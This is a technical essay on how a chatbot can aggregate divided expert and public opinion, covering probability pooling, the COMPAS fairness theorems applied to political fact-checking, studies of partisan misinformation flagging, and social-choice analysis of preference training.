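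The best-known alternative is geometric pooling. In the equal-weight version for two experts, the chatbot multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the general formula, which uses the weights as exponents. Another pair of economists shows that geometric pooling violates eventwise independence.

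| | Rents fall | Rents rise | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist 1 | 40 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| Economist 2 | 10 percent | 40 percent | 50 percent |
| Linear pool | 25 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| Geometric pool | 22 percent | 22 percent | 56 percent |

Both economists think there is a 50 percent chance that rents will change, but the geometric pool gives 44 percent. If the chatbot had asked them only whether rents would change, the geometric pool would have given 50 percent. So the answer a user gets could depend on how finely the chatbot divides the outcomes.

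### Pooling before or after new evidence

If a new study appears after the experts have given their forecasts, a chatbot can update the pooled forecast itself, or it can pool the forecasts again after the experts update them. With linear pooling, the two methods often give different results, though many theorists think the results should be the same.

In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang, 2024), Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance of no disease outbreak and a 10 percent chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Averaging their new forecasts gives a mild outbreak a 50 percent chance. Averaging their old forecasts instead gives 5 percent to a mild outbreak and 50 percent to a severe one, and updating that average on the news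 of an outbreak puts the chance of a mild one at 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

Geometric pooling gives the same result whether it comes before or after updating, provided that no expert rules out any outcome. (Alice and Bob between them rule out all three, so they have no geometric pool.) But it has a drawback, which an impossibility theorem in Yang's paper helps to show. The theorem concerns a decision maker who relies on several experts' beliefs about at least four possible states of the world and meets two unanimity conditions. Under the Pareto condition, if every expert's beliefs make one option at least as good as another, the decision maker must agree. Under monotonicity, if every expert comes to expect at least as much from an option as before, the decision maker can't value it less than before. Yang proves that if both conditions hold and the order of pooling and updating never affects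 the result, the decision maker must always adopt the beliefs of one particular expert.

Geometric pooling avoids this dictatorship by violating the Pareto condition. In the rent example, both economists consider a bet on change as good as a bet on no change, but someone using the geometric pool would prefer the bet on no change.

Yang argues that the order of averaging and updating should sometimes matter, not that one expert should decide everything. Alice gave the outbreak only a 10 percent chance, which is a reason to trust her less once it happens. Updating the old average takes this into account, while averaging the new forecasts ignores it. The argument is convincing if the aim is to find out how severe the outbreak is. Yang acknowledges that penalizing Alice may seem unfair if the aim is to make a decision on behalf of both experts. Using the average both before and after the news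 also has a practical drawback, because a clever opponent could offer whoever does so a series of bets that is sure to lose them money.

The two orders do agree under linear pooling if all the experts gave the new evidence the same probability. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, use "common ground" for claims to which everyone gives the same probability. In their example, three people disagree about whether new immigration policies are necessary, but all give a 70 percent chance to the claim that an ageing population is straining healthcare and pensions. When they learn that this claim is true, the pooled probability that new policies are necessary rises from 57 to 67 percent in either order. On a contested question, though, the experts often disagree about what the next study will find.

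### Keeping independent events independent

Averaging can also make two events appear correlated when every expert considers them independent. Suppose one expert thinks a drug has an 80 percent chance of being effective and an 80 percent chance of being safe, while another puts both at 20 percent. Both consider effectiveness and safety independent, so the first gives the drug a 64 percent chance of being both, and the second gives it 4 percent. The averages are 50 percent for effective, 50 percent for safe and 34 percent for both, but independence would require 25 percent for both. Under the averaged forecast, learning that the drug is safe would raise the chance that it is effective from 50 to 68 percent.

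Geometric pooling gives the correct 25 percent here, but it can fail when the experts divide the outcomes more finely. Suppose both experts give 25 percent to each of the four combinations of effective or not and safe or not. One expert splits the 25 percent for "effective and safe" into 20 percent for a strong effect and 5 percent for a weak one, and the other does the reverse. With these five outcomes, the geometric pool gives the drug a 47 percent chance of being effective, but only a 44 percent chance if it is safe.

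Dietrich and List report that neither linear nor geometric pooling preserves independence in general, unless one expert has all the weight. They also doubt that a pool should always preserve it. Two events can be independent in every expert's probabilities by accident, and it seems more important to preserve independence that reflects how the world works, such as that between two diseases with unrelated causes.

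| Demand | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Each event's pooled probability depends only on the experts' probabilities for it | Yes | Not with three or more outcomes |
| Pooling and updating give the same result in either order | Only in special cases, such as when the experts agreed on how likely the evidence was | Yes, if no expert rules out any outcome |
| Events that all experts consider independent stay independent | Not in general | Not in general |
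| Correct answer when both drug experts say 80 percent (94 percent) | No, 80 percent | No, 80 percent |

Geometric pooling therefore doesn't fix the calibration problem. Any method that preserves unanimity gives 80 percent when both experts say 80 percent, so preserving unanimity is a mistake when the experts have separate evidence. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of tracking the truth, even if it gives more competent experts more weight.

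### Correcting the average

One remedy is to recalibrate the average. A developer checks how often events happened at each past average and learns, for example, that 80 percent should become 94 percent. Gneiting and Ranjan study several adjustments of this kind, including one from their 2010 work that passes the average through an adjustable curve. Recalibration doesn't require knowing what evidence the experts used, but it does require many similar questions with known answers, and experts whose evidence overlaps to about the same degree each time. If the next two experts have read only the same trial, 80 percent is correct, and raising it to 94 percent makes the chatbot overconfident.

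Recalibration also discards information. An average of 80 percent could come from forecasts of 80 and 80 percent or of 99 and 61 percent. If the experts have independent evidence and the starting odds are even, the correct probability is about 94 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second, but a method that uses only the average must give the same answer in both.

Another remedy is to work out what information the experts share, as Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016) do in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. In the drug example, each expert's forecast corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Because the evidence is independent and the starting odds are even, the chatbot can multiply the two experts' odds to get 16 to 1, or 94 percent.

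This method requires knowing the starting probability. If 80 percent of such drugs were effective to begin with, an expert who says 80 percent has learned nothing from the test. Two such forecasts should leave the probability at 80 percent, so multiplying the odds would be wrong. The method also requires knowing how the experts' errors overlap. Suppose the starting odds are even and each test is still right 80 percent of the time, but the errors may be related in any way. When both experts say 80 percent, the correct probability could be anywhere from 75 to 100 percent. It is 100 percent if the tests never give a false positive on the same drug, and 75 percent if they always give their false positives together but never miss an effective drug together.

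*Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* considers experts who start with the same probabilities and then see different data. It gives the best pool when the data are conditionally independent, and the best averaging weights for some problems where the data are conditionally dependent. Ideally the experts would combine their evidence, but Gneiting and Ranjan quote earlier researchers who say they usually can't, because there may be too much data, companies may keep it confidential, and experts may be unable to say what their intuitions rest on. A chatbot that can search the literature could at least check whether two experts cite the same trial, which would often be enough to settle whether their agreement should count as one piece of evidence or two.

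### One number or two

As with shares of public opinion, a chatbot can avoid the conflict by reporting the evidence and the experts' views separately. It could say, "There is about a 94 percent chance that the drug works. Two experts, using separate tests, each put it at 80 percent." But that takes two sentences, and perhaps a third, because many users will wonder how the combined figure can be higher than either expert's.

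If there is room for only one number, the right choice depends on what the user wants to know. Someone deciding whether to take the drug needs the calibrated probability, while someone asking what the panel thinks could get the average, as long as the chatbot calls it the experts' average and not the chance that the drug works. The split among the experts is more informative than the average, which is 50 percent both when two experts agree on 50 percent and when one says 80 percent and the other says 20.

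Probabilities are less useful when the question is partly about values. Gordienko and colleagues' example gives a 67 percent chance that new immigration policies are "necessary", but whether they are necessary depends on what one wants from immigration as well as on how the economy will develop. When a dispute is purely about values, like the one over the scholarship, no probability can answer the question, though a chatbot can still report how many people take each side.

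## A risk score, a fact-checker and the fairness theorems

A model's forecasts can be calibrated and still be wrong more often for one group than for another. That is a problem if neutrality means equal error rates for both political sides. The theorems on this conflict came out of a dispute over criminal courts.

COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) gives the rates in the first three rows below, where a score above 4 counts as high risk. The last row follows from them.

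| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51 percent | 39 percent |
| Share with a high-risk score among those who did not reoffend | 45 percent | 23 percent |
| Share with a low-risk score among those who did reoffend | 28 percent | 48 percent |
| Share who reoffended among those with a high-risk score | 62 percent | 59 percent |

ProPublica and its critics cited different figures, and both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica relied on the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe replied with the last row, where the groups are nearly equal. Other critics added that each score from 1 to 10 meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group.

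Differences in criminal history explain some of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a high-risk score. A longer version of the paper, Chouldechova (2017), adjusts for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge, which lowers the figure to 1.7.

### Two theorems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked whether a score could satisfy everyone in this dispute. They set three conditions for a score that states a probability:

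- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 30 percent of the people who get a score of 30 percent go on to reoffend, and so on for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only in two special cases. One is perfect prediction, where everyone gets a score of 0 or 100 percent and the score is always right. The other is equal base rates, where the same share of each group reoffends. Giving everybody that share as their score then meets the conditions, but a judge learns nothing from it about any particular defendant.

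To prove this, let p be the base rate in a group, x the average score of those who don't reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranging gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. That is possible only if p/(1 − p) is also the same, which means equal base rates, or if y is 1 and x is 0, which means perfect prediction.

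Suppose a calibrated score averaged 60 percent among reoffenders in both groups. Given the Broward County base rates, it would then have to average 42 percent among Black defendants who did not reoffend and 26 percent among white defendants who did not. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so it covers a judge's estimates as well as a program's, even if the program doesn't know which group a defendant belongs to.

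Chouldechova's result concerns labels instead of probabilities, and it uses four quantities. The base rate, p, is again the share of a group who reoffend. The miss rate, m, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low risk. Precision, v, is the share of high-risk labels that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program labels high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly labels (1 − m)pN of them high risk. For every v correct labels there are 1 − v wrong ones, so the number of wrong labels is (1 − m)pN × (1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the identity:

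False-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, the last two factors are equal and the first is not, so the false-positive rates must differ. The exception is when precision is 100 percent, which means nobody in either group is wrongly labeled high-risk. A program can meet this exception without predicting perfectly, because it can still miss some reoffenders. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem rules out that imperfect case, because a low-risk label would then mean a different chance of reoffending in each group.

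### The same arithmetic for political claims

In a fact-checking version of this example, political claims replace the defendants, and a model that flags claims as false replaces the risk score. Sides X and Y each make 1,000 claims, of which 300 of X's and 100 of Y's are false. For each side, 80 percent of the claims the model flags are false, and it misses 20 percent of the false claims. These figures are invented, and either side of any political divide could be X.

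| | Side X | Side Y |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 700 | 900 |
| False claims | 300 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 240 | 80 |
| Wrongful flags | 60 | 20 |
| Wrongful flags as a share of true claims | 8.6 percent | 2.2 percent |

A truthful speaker is almost four times as likely to be flagged on side X as on side Y. X's supporters can call that bias, but the developer can answer that flags are equally reliable for both sides and that the model catches the same share of each side's falsehoods.

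How much the difference matters depends on what a flag does. Chouldechova shows that if high-risk defendants get a longer sentence, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false-positive rate serve more time on average than those in the other group, and the extra time is proportional to the gap between the two rates. If a flag halves a claim's readership, X's true claims lose an average of 4.3 percent of their readers and Y's lose 1.1 percent.

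The developer could instead have the model wrongly flag the same share of each side's true claims, 5 percent. The total would stay at 80 wrongful flags, with 35 for X and 45 for Y. But if the miss rate stays at 20 percent, flags on X's claims would be right 87 percent of the time and flags on Y's only 64 percent. A reader who knew this would trust the flags on Y's claims less, and Y's supporters could reasonably complain that the model flags their side on weaker evidence.

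Cutting X's rate of wrongful flags to Y's 2.2 percent while keeping precision at 80 percent is much worse, because the model would have to miss 79 percent of X's false claims. Raising Y's rate to X's level at that precision is impossible. It would take more than 300 correct flags, and Y has made only 100 false claims.

Some people would rather the model flag both sides equally often. Suppose it flags 200 claims from each. Even if it chooses them as well as possible, it misses 100 of X's false claims and flags 100 of Y's true ones, so it misjudges 10 percent of each side's claims. *Embracing Contradiction* cites a theorem by Zhao and Gordon that when a model flags two groups at the same rate, its error rates for the groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates, which here is 20 percentage points.

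Stating probabilities doesn't solve this problem, although it avoids the contradictions of majority voting, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem is about probabilities. If the model is calibrated for each side and gives both sides' false claims an average 70 percent chance of being false, it must give X's true claims an average 13 percent chance of being false and Y's true claims 3 percent.

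### Do flagging rates differ by party?

Two American studies suggest that, on social media in recent years, the two sides have made false claims at different rates. If the rates were equal, the theorems would not rule out a neutral fact-checker.

Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues published the first in *Nature* in October 2024. MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes their sample of 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 presidential election, half of whom had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

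The researchers then looked at the links each group had shared in the month before the election. They had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, and had members of the public do the same. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries from 2016 to 2023.

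Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* addresses the objection that whoever defines misinformation can build a political bias into the definition. It explains that the objection has limited force here because the public ratings came from a politically balanced sample of 970 people, and the gap remained when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings.

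The study is weaker on why Twitter suspended people. Nobody outside the company knows the reason for each suspension, and the similarity between the ratios of 4.4 and 4 doesn't show that low-quality links were the cause. Mosleh and colleagues say their results don't rule out bias by the platform. They argue that unequal suspensions alone don't demonstrate it, and the arithmetic for X and Y supports that argument.

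Site ratings are also a crude guide to individual claims, since an unreliable site can publish a true story. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided this problem by studying Community Notes, the system in which users of X (formerly Twitter) write corrections to each other's posts. Other users rate the notes, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

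The data covered 218,382 notes that users proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. The researchers inferred posters' parties mainly from the accounts they followed. Republicans wrote 60 percent of the posts that attracted a proposed note. Most proposed notes failed. On Joe Biden's posts, for example, 13 of 1,011 succeeded. The success rate was 10.4 percent for notes on Republican posts and 6.8 percent for notes on Democratic posts. Of the 19,569 successful notes, 70 percent were on Republican posts.

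Renault and colleagues found more posts by Democrats than by Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the", so a larger number of Republicans on the platform doesn't seem to explain the imbalance. The imbalance also grew when a note needed support from both camps, whereas it should have shrunk if the cause were that most note writers are Democrats.

The gap varied by subject. Among posts with successful notes, Republicans wrote 82 percent of those on health and 64 percent of those on the economy. So a model could have equal error rates overall and unequal ones on a particular topic. Chouldechova found something similar in Broward County, where the racial gap in false positives persisted among defendants with few prior offences.

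The evidence on politicians points the same way. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that, by one database's ratings, 5.9 percent of Republican politicians' links went to untrustworthy sites in 2016–2018, rising to 11.3 percent in 2020–2022. The Democrats' share was under 1 percent in both periods. The reasons are still disputed. One possibility is that people like to share attacks on the other party, and attacks on Democrats appear mostly in less reliable outlets.

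None of this shows that one party's supporters are more prone to falsehood in general. People who post about politics are not typical voters, and the pattern may differ in other periods. After the 2016 election, for example, Democrats presumably shared more dubious excuses for losing.

### Who decides what is false

Chouldechova warns that the COMPAS data record only the reoffenders whom the authorities caught. In the statistics the paper cites, American police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates and all error rates calculated from them will be wrong.

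Fact-checking has the same weakness. Suppose sides X and Y each make 200 false claims, but the people who compile the test set spot 180 of X's and only 100 of Y's. The recorded base rates differ although the true ones are equal. If a model correctly flags one of Y's 100 missed false claims, the test counts that flag as wrongful.

Requiring agreement between camps reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If one party's supporters are especially reluctant to approve notes against their own side, that party's false posts will go without a note more often, and nobody could tell from the note counts. Renault and colleagues say that bias among the raters cannot explain their result. That seems slightly too strong, though a bias large enough to produce the whole ratio of 2.3 would be surprising.

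A bigger limitation for contested questions is that claims on which the camps disagree rarely get a published note. The researchers' announcement, *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* (2025), gives examples such as fan-made footage passed off as a leaked video game and a photo of a flood in Jakarta captioned as New York. These are easy cases, and the study provides little evidence about the rates of false claims on, for instance, the effects of immigration on wages.

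It also counts all flags without identifying which were wrongful. To apply Chouldechova's identity to real parties, a researcher would need each party's base rate and the precision and miss rate of the flags. Neither study measured all three.

Who makes the judgment also affects whether people believe it. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* estimates that replacing an expert's flag with a community note would make Trump supporters 4.5 percentage points more likely to identify misleading posts that suit their politics, and Biden supporters 2.4 points more likely. These effects are modest, and the paper found no significant difference for posts that went against people's politics.

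### From one classifier to a general-purpose model

Unlike the fact-checker for X and Y, which does one job on one set of claims, a chatbot answers questions about everything, for people everywhere. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this breadth makes the usual definitions of fairness either inapplicable or unworkable. The theorems show only that several measures of fairness conflict, but the paper argues that a general-purpose model can't be fair even by a single demanding measure.

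Part of the argument is that group membership is hard to hide from a language model. A bank can delete the "gender" column from its loan data, but a language model learns from ordinary text, which is full of clues about who wrote it. Models can guess people's age, sex and location from their Reddit posts. Removing these clues would damage the text. If a story says that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting the country removes the reason. A fact-checking model could likewise often tell from a claim's vocabulary which party it came from, even with the speaker's name removed.

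For political claims, the most important result is a proof, cited by Anthis and colleagues, that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population to which someone might apply it. A court can check a risk score against the defendants in its own county, but there is no obvious equivalent for a chatbot.

The X and Y example shows why. Suppose the developer keeps the original model, but after an election X makes 100 false claims and Y makes 300, the reverse of before. If the model still misses 20 percent of falsehoods and wrongly flags 8.6 percent of X's true claims and 2.2 percent of Y's, its flags are now right 51 percent of the time for X and 94 percent for Y. Its precision is no longer equal for the two sides, even though the model is the same. This could also happen if the developer deployed it in another country, or if users started asking it about different claims.

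Anthis and colleagues also point out that a system can fail a fairness test even if each of its parts passes. This could happen when a chatbot picks out which statements in a speech need checking and sends them to a second model for a verdict.

Their case is strong against any general certificate that a chatbot is fair, but weaker against a narrower claim, such as that a model had similar error rates for two parties on 2,000 checked statements from one campaign. They don't deny this and recommend evaluations tied to particular uses. They also acknowledge that their argument isn't mathematical and leaves open how far real systems can partly satisfy the measures.

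### How close is close enough?

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about partly satisfying the fairness criteria. They argue that people who build such systems seldom need exact equality, and that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false-positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. They find that when small gaps are allowed, many possible models nearly equalize precision, miss rates and false-positive rates, even when base rates differ moderately. Experiments on five real datasets support this.

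The fact-checker can keep the gap between X and Y to 5 points or less on all three measures. If its precision is 82.5 percent for X and 77.5 percent for Y, and its miss rate is 20 percent for both, it wrongly flags 7.3 percent of X's true claims and 2.6 percent of Y's, a gap of 4.7 points.

Bell and colleagues also found that fairness can be easier to achieve when a system can select only a few cases, such as a fixed number of job interviews. The identity suggests a reason. A fact-checker that flags only the claims it rates most likely to be false will usually have higher precision and miss more falsehoods, and both changes lower the false-positive rate. If it has 95 percent precision and misses half of all false claims, it wrongly flags 1.1 percent of X's true claims and 0.3 percent of Y's.

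Yet X's truthful speakers are still almost four times as likely to be flagged. When precision and miss rates are equal across the groups, this ratio depends only on the base rates, so greater caution shrinks the gap in percentage points without changing the ratio. This partly explains why researchers disagree about approximate fairness. Anthis and colleagues say that the measures conflict "even to an approximation", and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly meet their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But they define "nearly" in proportional terms, while Bell and colleagues count percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues also don't state in their theorem how quickly the allowed difference in base rates grows with the tolerance.

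The gap in percentage points seems to be the better measure of how many truthful people a model harms, while the ratio seems to better predict whether one side will feel singled out. With a tolerance of 10 points, the original fact-checker would have passed, since its rates were 8.6 and 2.2 percent, but X's supporters probably would not have accepted it as neutral. COMPAS would have failed because its gap was 22 points.

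*Embracing Contradiction* instead proposes keeping all the conflicting measures as separate objectives. Each one represents somebody's idea of fairness, so a developer who removes the false-positive rate to make the rest consistent no longer counts the harm to truthful speakers. The paper recommends stating how far each measure may drift and publishing a sheet that explains what each one captures and whose values it reflects. It also argues that training a model on several competing goals makes the model more robust, though its evidence comes from tasks such as medical imaging.

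This is good advice for an audit. A table of precision, miss rates and wrongful flags for each party would be more informative than a single bias score, and it would let readers see which inequality the developer had accepted. But the model must either flag a claim or not, so somebody still has to choose the threshold for flagging, and that choice determines which measure will be unequal between the parties.

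### Claims without a truth value

The theorems apply only if each claim is true or false and belongs to an identifiable side. Political speech often fails the second requirement. Members of both parties may repeat the same false figure about crime, and many claims come from people with no party. An evaluator has to decide which side to assign these claims to, and that choice can change the base rates.

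A chatbot's answer may also contain a dozen claims with different degrees of confidence and flag none of them. An evaluator could split the answer into sentences and score each one, but would need to know which are true. On a contested question of fact, that may take years to establish. Until then, nobody can measure the error rates, although the theorems still hold because they don't depend on anyone knowing the truth. Evaluators have to test models on settled claims and hope the models behave similarly on unsettled ones.

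The theorems don't apply to disagreements about values, because there is no correct label to count mistakes against. A model that flags "The carbon tax is unfair to rural families" as false treats a value judgment as a factual error, which is a fault even if it does this equally often to both sides.

Unequal base rates therefore can't excuse unequal treatment in disputes about values. If a chatbot describes one side's moral views more warmly than the other's, its developer can't justify this by saying that the other side gets its facts wrong more often. Neutrality on values needs a different test, such as whether both sides approve of the answer. If written rules require a model to be both truthful and neutral, the fairness theorems create a conflict only over factual claims, and only if "neutral" means equal error rates or equal numbers of flags.

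## How preference training picks one answer for a divided public

When a question has no agreed answer, developers can still train a model on the replies people prefer. They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which combines many people's judgments before any user asks a question.

Suppose 100 people judge three answers to the question of whether a city should cap rents. Answer A says yes, answer B says no, and answer H hedges by giving the case for both sides. The table shows the utility of each answer, which is how much people value it on a scale from 0 to 1.

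| | A | H | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 40 people | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Everyone likes H almost as much as their favourite, so it has the highest average. Preference training can still choose A.

### From comparisons to a score

Preference training starts with a model that can already write fluent answers. Developers have it write two answers to the same question and ask a person which is better. Such comparisons are popular because they are simple, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people may prefer a confident answer even when it is wrong.

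Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a language model altered to produce a single score instead of text. Training adjusts the scores to fit the Bradley–Terry formula, in which answer x beats answer y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance of winning. The formula has no term for who is judging, so it treats disagreement between people as noise.

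Finally, developers train the original model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it used to answer.

If people always choose the answer they value more, every pair in the rent example splits 60–40, with A ahead of H and B, and H ahead of B. The best-fitting scores are 0.27 for A, 0 for H and −0.27 for B. These scores predict that A beats H 57 percent of the time and B 63 percent of the time. The true rate is 60 percent against each, which the predictions match only on average.

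Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted ranking agrees with the Borda count. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. All answers face the same mix of opponents, so an answer with a higher score has a higher predicted share of wins, and therefore a higher actual share. An answer's Borda count is a rescaled version of its share of wins against randomly drawn opponents, so the two rankings are the same.

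The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the underlying identity in 1929, in work on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) restated it for RLHF in cases where people differ in ways the data don't record. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

In the rent example, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, H 50 percent and B 40 percent. So A comes first under both majority voting and the Borda count, although its average utility is the lowest of the three.

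The Borda count sometimes favours compromises, as its reputation suggests. If 45 people rank the options A > H > B, 40 rank them B > H > A, and 15 put H first, the compromise H wins despite having the fewest first choices. But if there are only two camps, with opposite rankings and H in the middle of both, H wins exactly half its comparisons and the larger camp's favourite gets a higher score.

The last step of training can exaggerate a small lead. In theory, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(s × r), where r is the answer's reward and s is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. If the original model gave A, H and B equally often, the trained model gives A 43 percent of the time when s is 1 and 93 percent when s is 10.

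The result also depends on which answers people compare. Suppose the candidates include two paraphrases of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. Under the Borda count, B now wins with 280 points to A's 240 and H's 220, although 60 people still prefer A to every version of B. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but developers then have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

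### Utility distortion and its bounds

The best answer in the rent example has an average utility of 0.9, and A has 0.6. The ratio is 1.5, which is the utility distortion of choosing A. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the distortion of a training method f as its worst case over all populations, given unlimited comparisons:

Distortion of f = the largest possible value of (highest average utility of any answer) / (average utility of the answers f produces)

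A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as possible on average. Its answers can still be false, because people may value a false answer highly.

Gölz and colleagues assume that people choose somewhat randomly. A person picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function, u is that person's utility, and β measures how reliably their choices follow it. If people pick an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99 percent of cases, β is about 4.6.

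That randomness helps in the rent example. With β at 4.6, the 60 people who slightly prefer A to H choose A only 61 percent of the time, while the 40 who strongly prefer H choose H 98 percent of the time. H then wins 63 percent of its comparisons with A, and training picks H. A overtakes H only if β exceeds about 19.5, where a person who values A 0.1 more than H picks A 88 percent of the time. So the distortion of 1.5 requires nearly noise-free choices. But with β at 4.6, A still beats B 55 percent of the time even though A has lower average utility, so training would pick the worse answer if A and B were the only two.

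The table gives the approximate bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove for large β.

| Method | No limit on drift | Limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Standard preference training | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

β/2 approximates the exact value, (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6. Standard training without a limit on drift has a distortion between that value and its square, about 5.5. The same results hold for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut that skips the separate reward model.

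A small variation on the proof's example shows why no method can do better than β/2. Suppose β is 4.6 and about 19 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 81 percent value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority chooses it 99 percent of the time and the majority rejects it 61 percent of the time. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split. Across the whole population, every comparison splits evenly, so nothing in the data identifies the special answer, even though its average utility is about 2.3 times that of any other.

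Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model, and it does so without scores. If majority preferences form a cycle, as with the three options for the drug, the model varies its answer. With noise-free choices in the rent example, Nash learning would also choose A, because A beats both alternatives. Its guarantee gets worse as β rises, because more reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

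The limit on drift is meant to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward model, but it can also make those errors matter more. In a numerical version of Gölz and colleagues' example, 95 percent of people value a popular answer at 1, a mediocre answer at 0.2 and a fringe answer at 0, while the other 5 percent value only the fringe answer, at 1. With β at 4.6, the fringe answer beats the popular one in 5.9 percent of comparisons, and the mediocre answer beats it in 4.8 percent. If the popular answer appears in the data 100 times as often as each of the others, comparisons with it largely determine the scores, and the fringe answer scores higher than the mediocre one.

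This does no harm if the model can switch to the popular answer. But if the original model almost never gives that answer, a limit on how far training can move the model may rule it out, leaving only the other two. Standard training then favours the fringe answer (average utility 0.05) over the mediocre one (0.19). Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares the model only with others under the same limit, and 68 percent of people prefer the mediocre answer to the fringe one.

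These are worst-case bounds, so they don't show that deployed models have high distortion. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how badly standard training can do when the compared answers come from the original model. That setup is probably closer to normal practice than their example.

### When one reward model scores everything

The Borda result assumes that every answer can have its own score, but a real reward model has to score answers it has never seen. It turns each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and calculates a score from that. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the reward model's avoidable error splits exactly into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and the other from preferences that no set of scores can fit.

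In their example, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two thirds of the time. A crude representation that can't distinguish the first answer from the third must predict an even split between them, which is wrong. A richer one can tell all three apart, but no scores can rank every answer above the one it beats. As the representation gets richer, the lower bound on the first kind of error falls and a lower bound on the second rises.

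In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, total error was often lowest for a medium-sized representation. Cycles alone can't explain this, because a richer representation can ignore its extra detail and should fit at least as well overall, given unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring step. Even so, richer representations can't remove the error that cycles cause as long as each answer gets only one score.

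A reward model that scores every answer by one formula can violate unanimity (Arrow's weak Pareto condition), which the Borda count satisfies. A 2024 proof showed that a linear reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, can rank one answer above another that every voter prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) builds on that proof and treats written principles as the voters. An answer could then score higher than its rival despite being less helpful and more toxic.

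This happens because the same weights determine every score. Training chooses weights that fit the comparisons as a whole, and pairs that are common or have very different features influence those weights most. The trained model can therefore rank a rarer or more similar pair in the wrong order even when all the voters agree about it.

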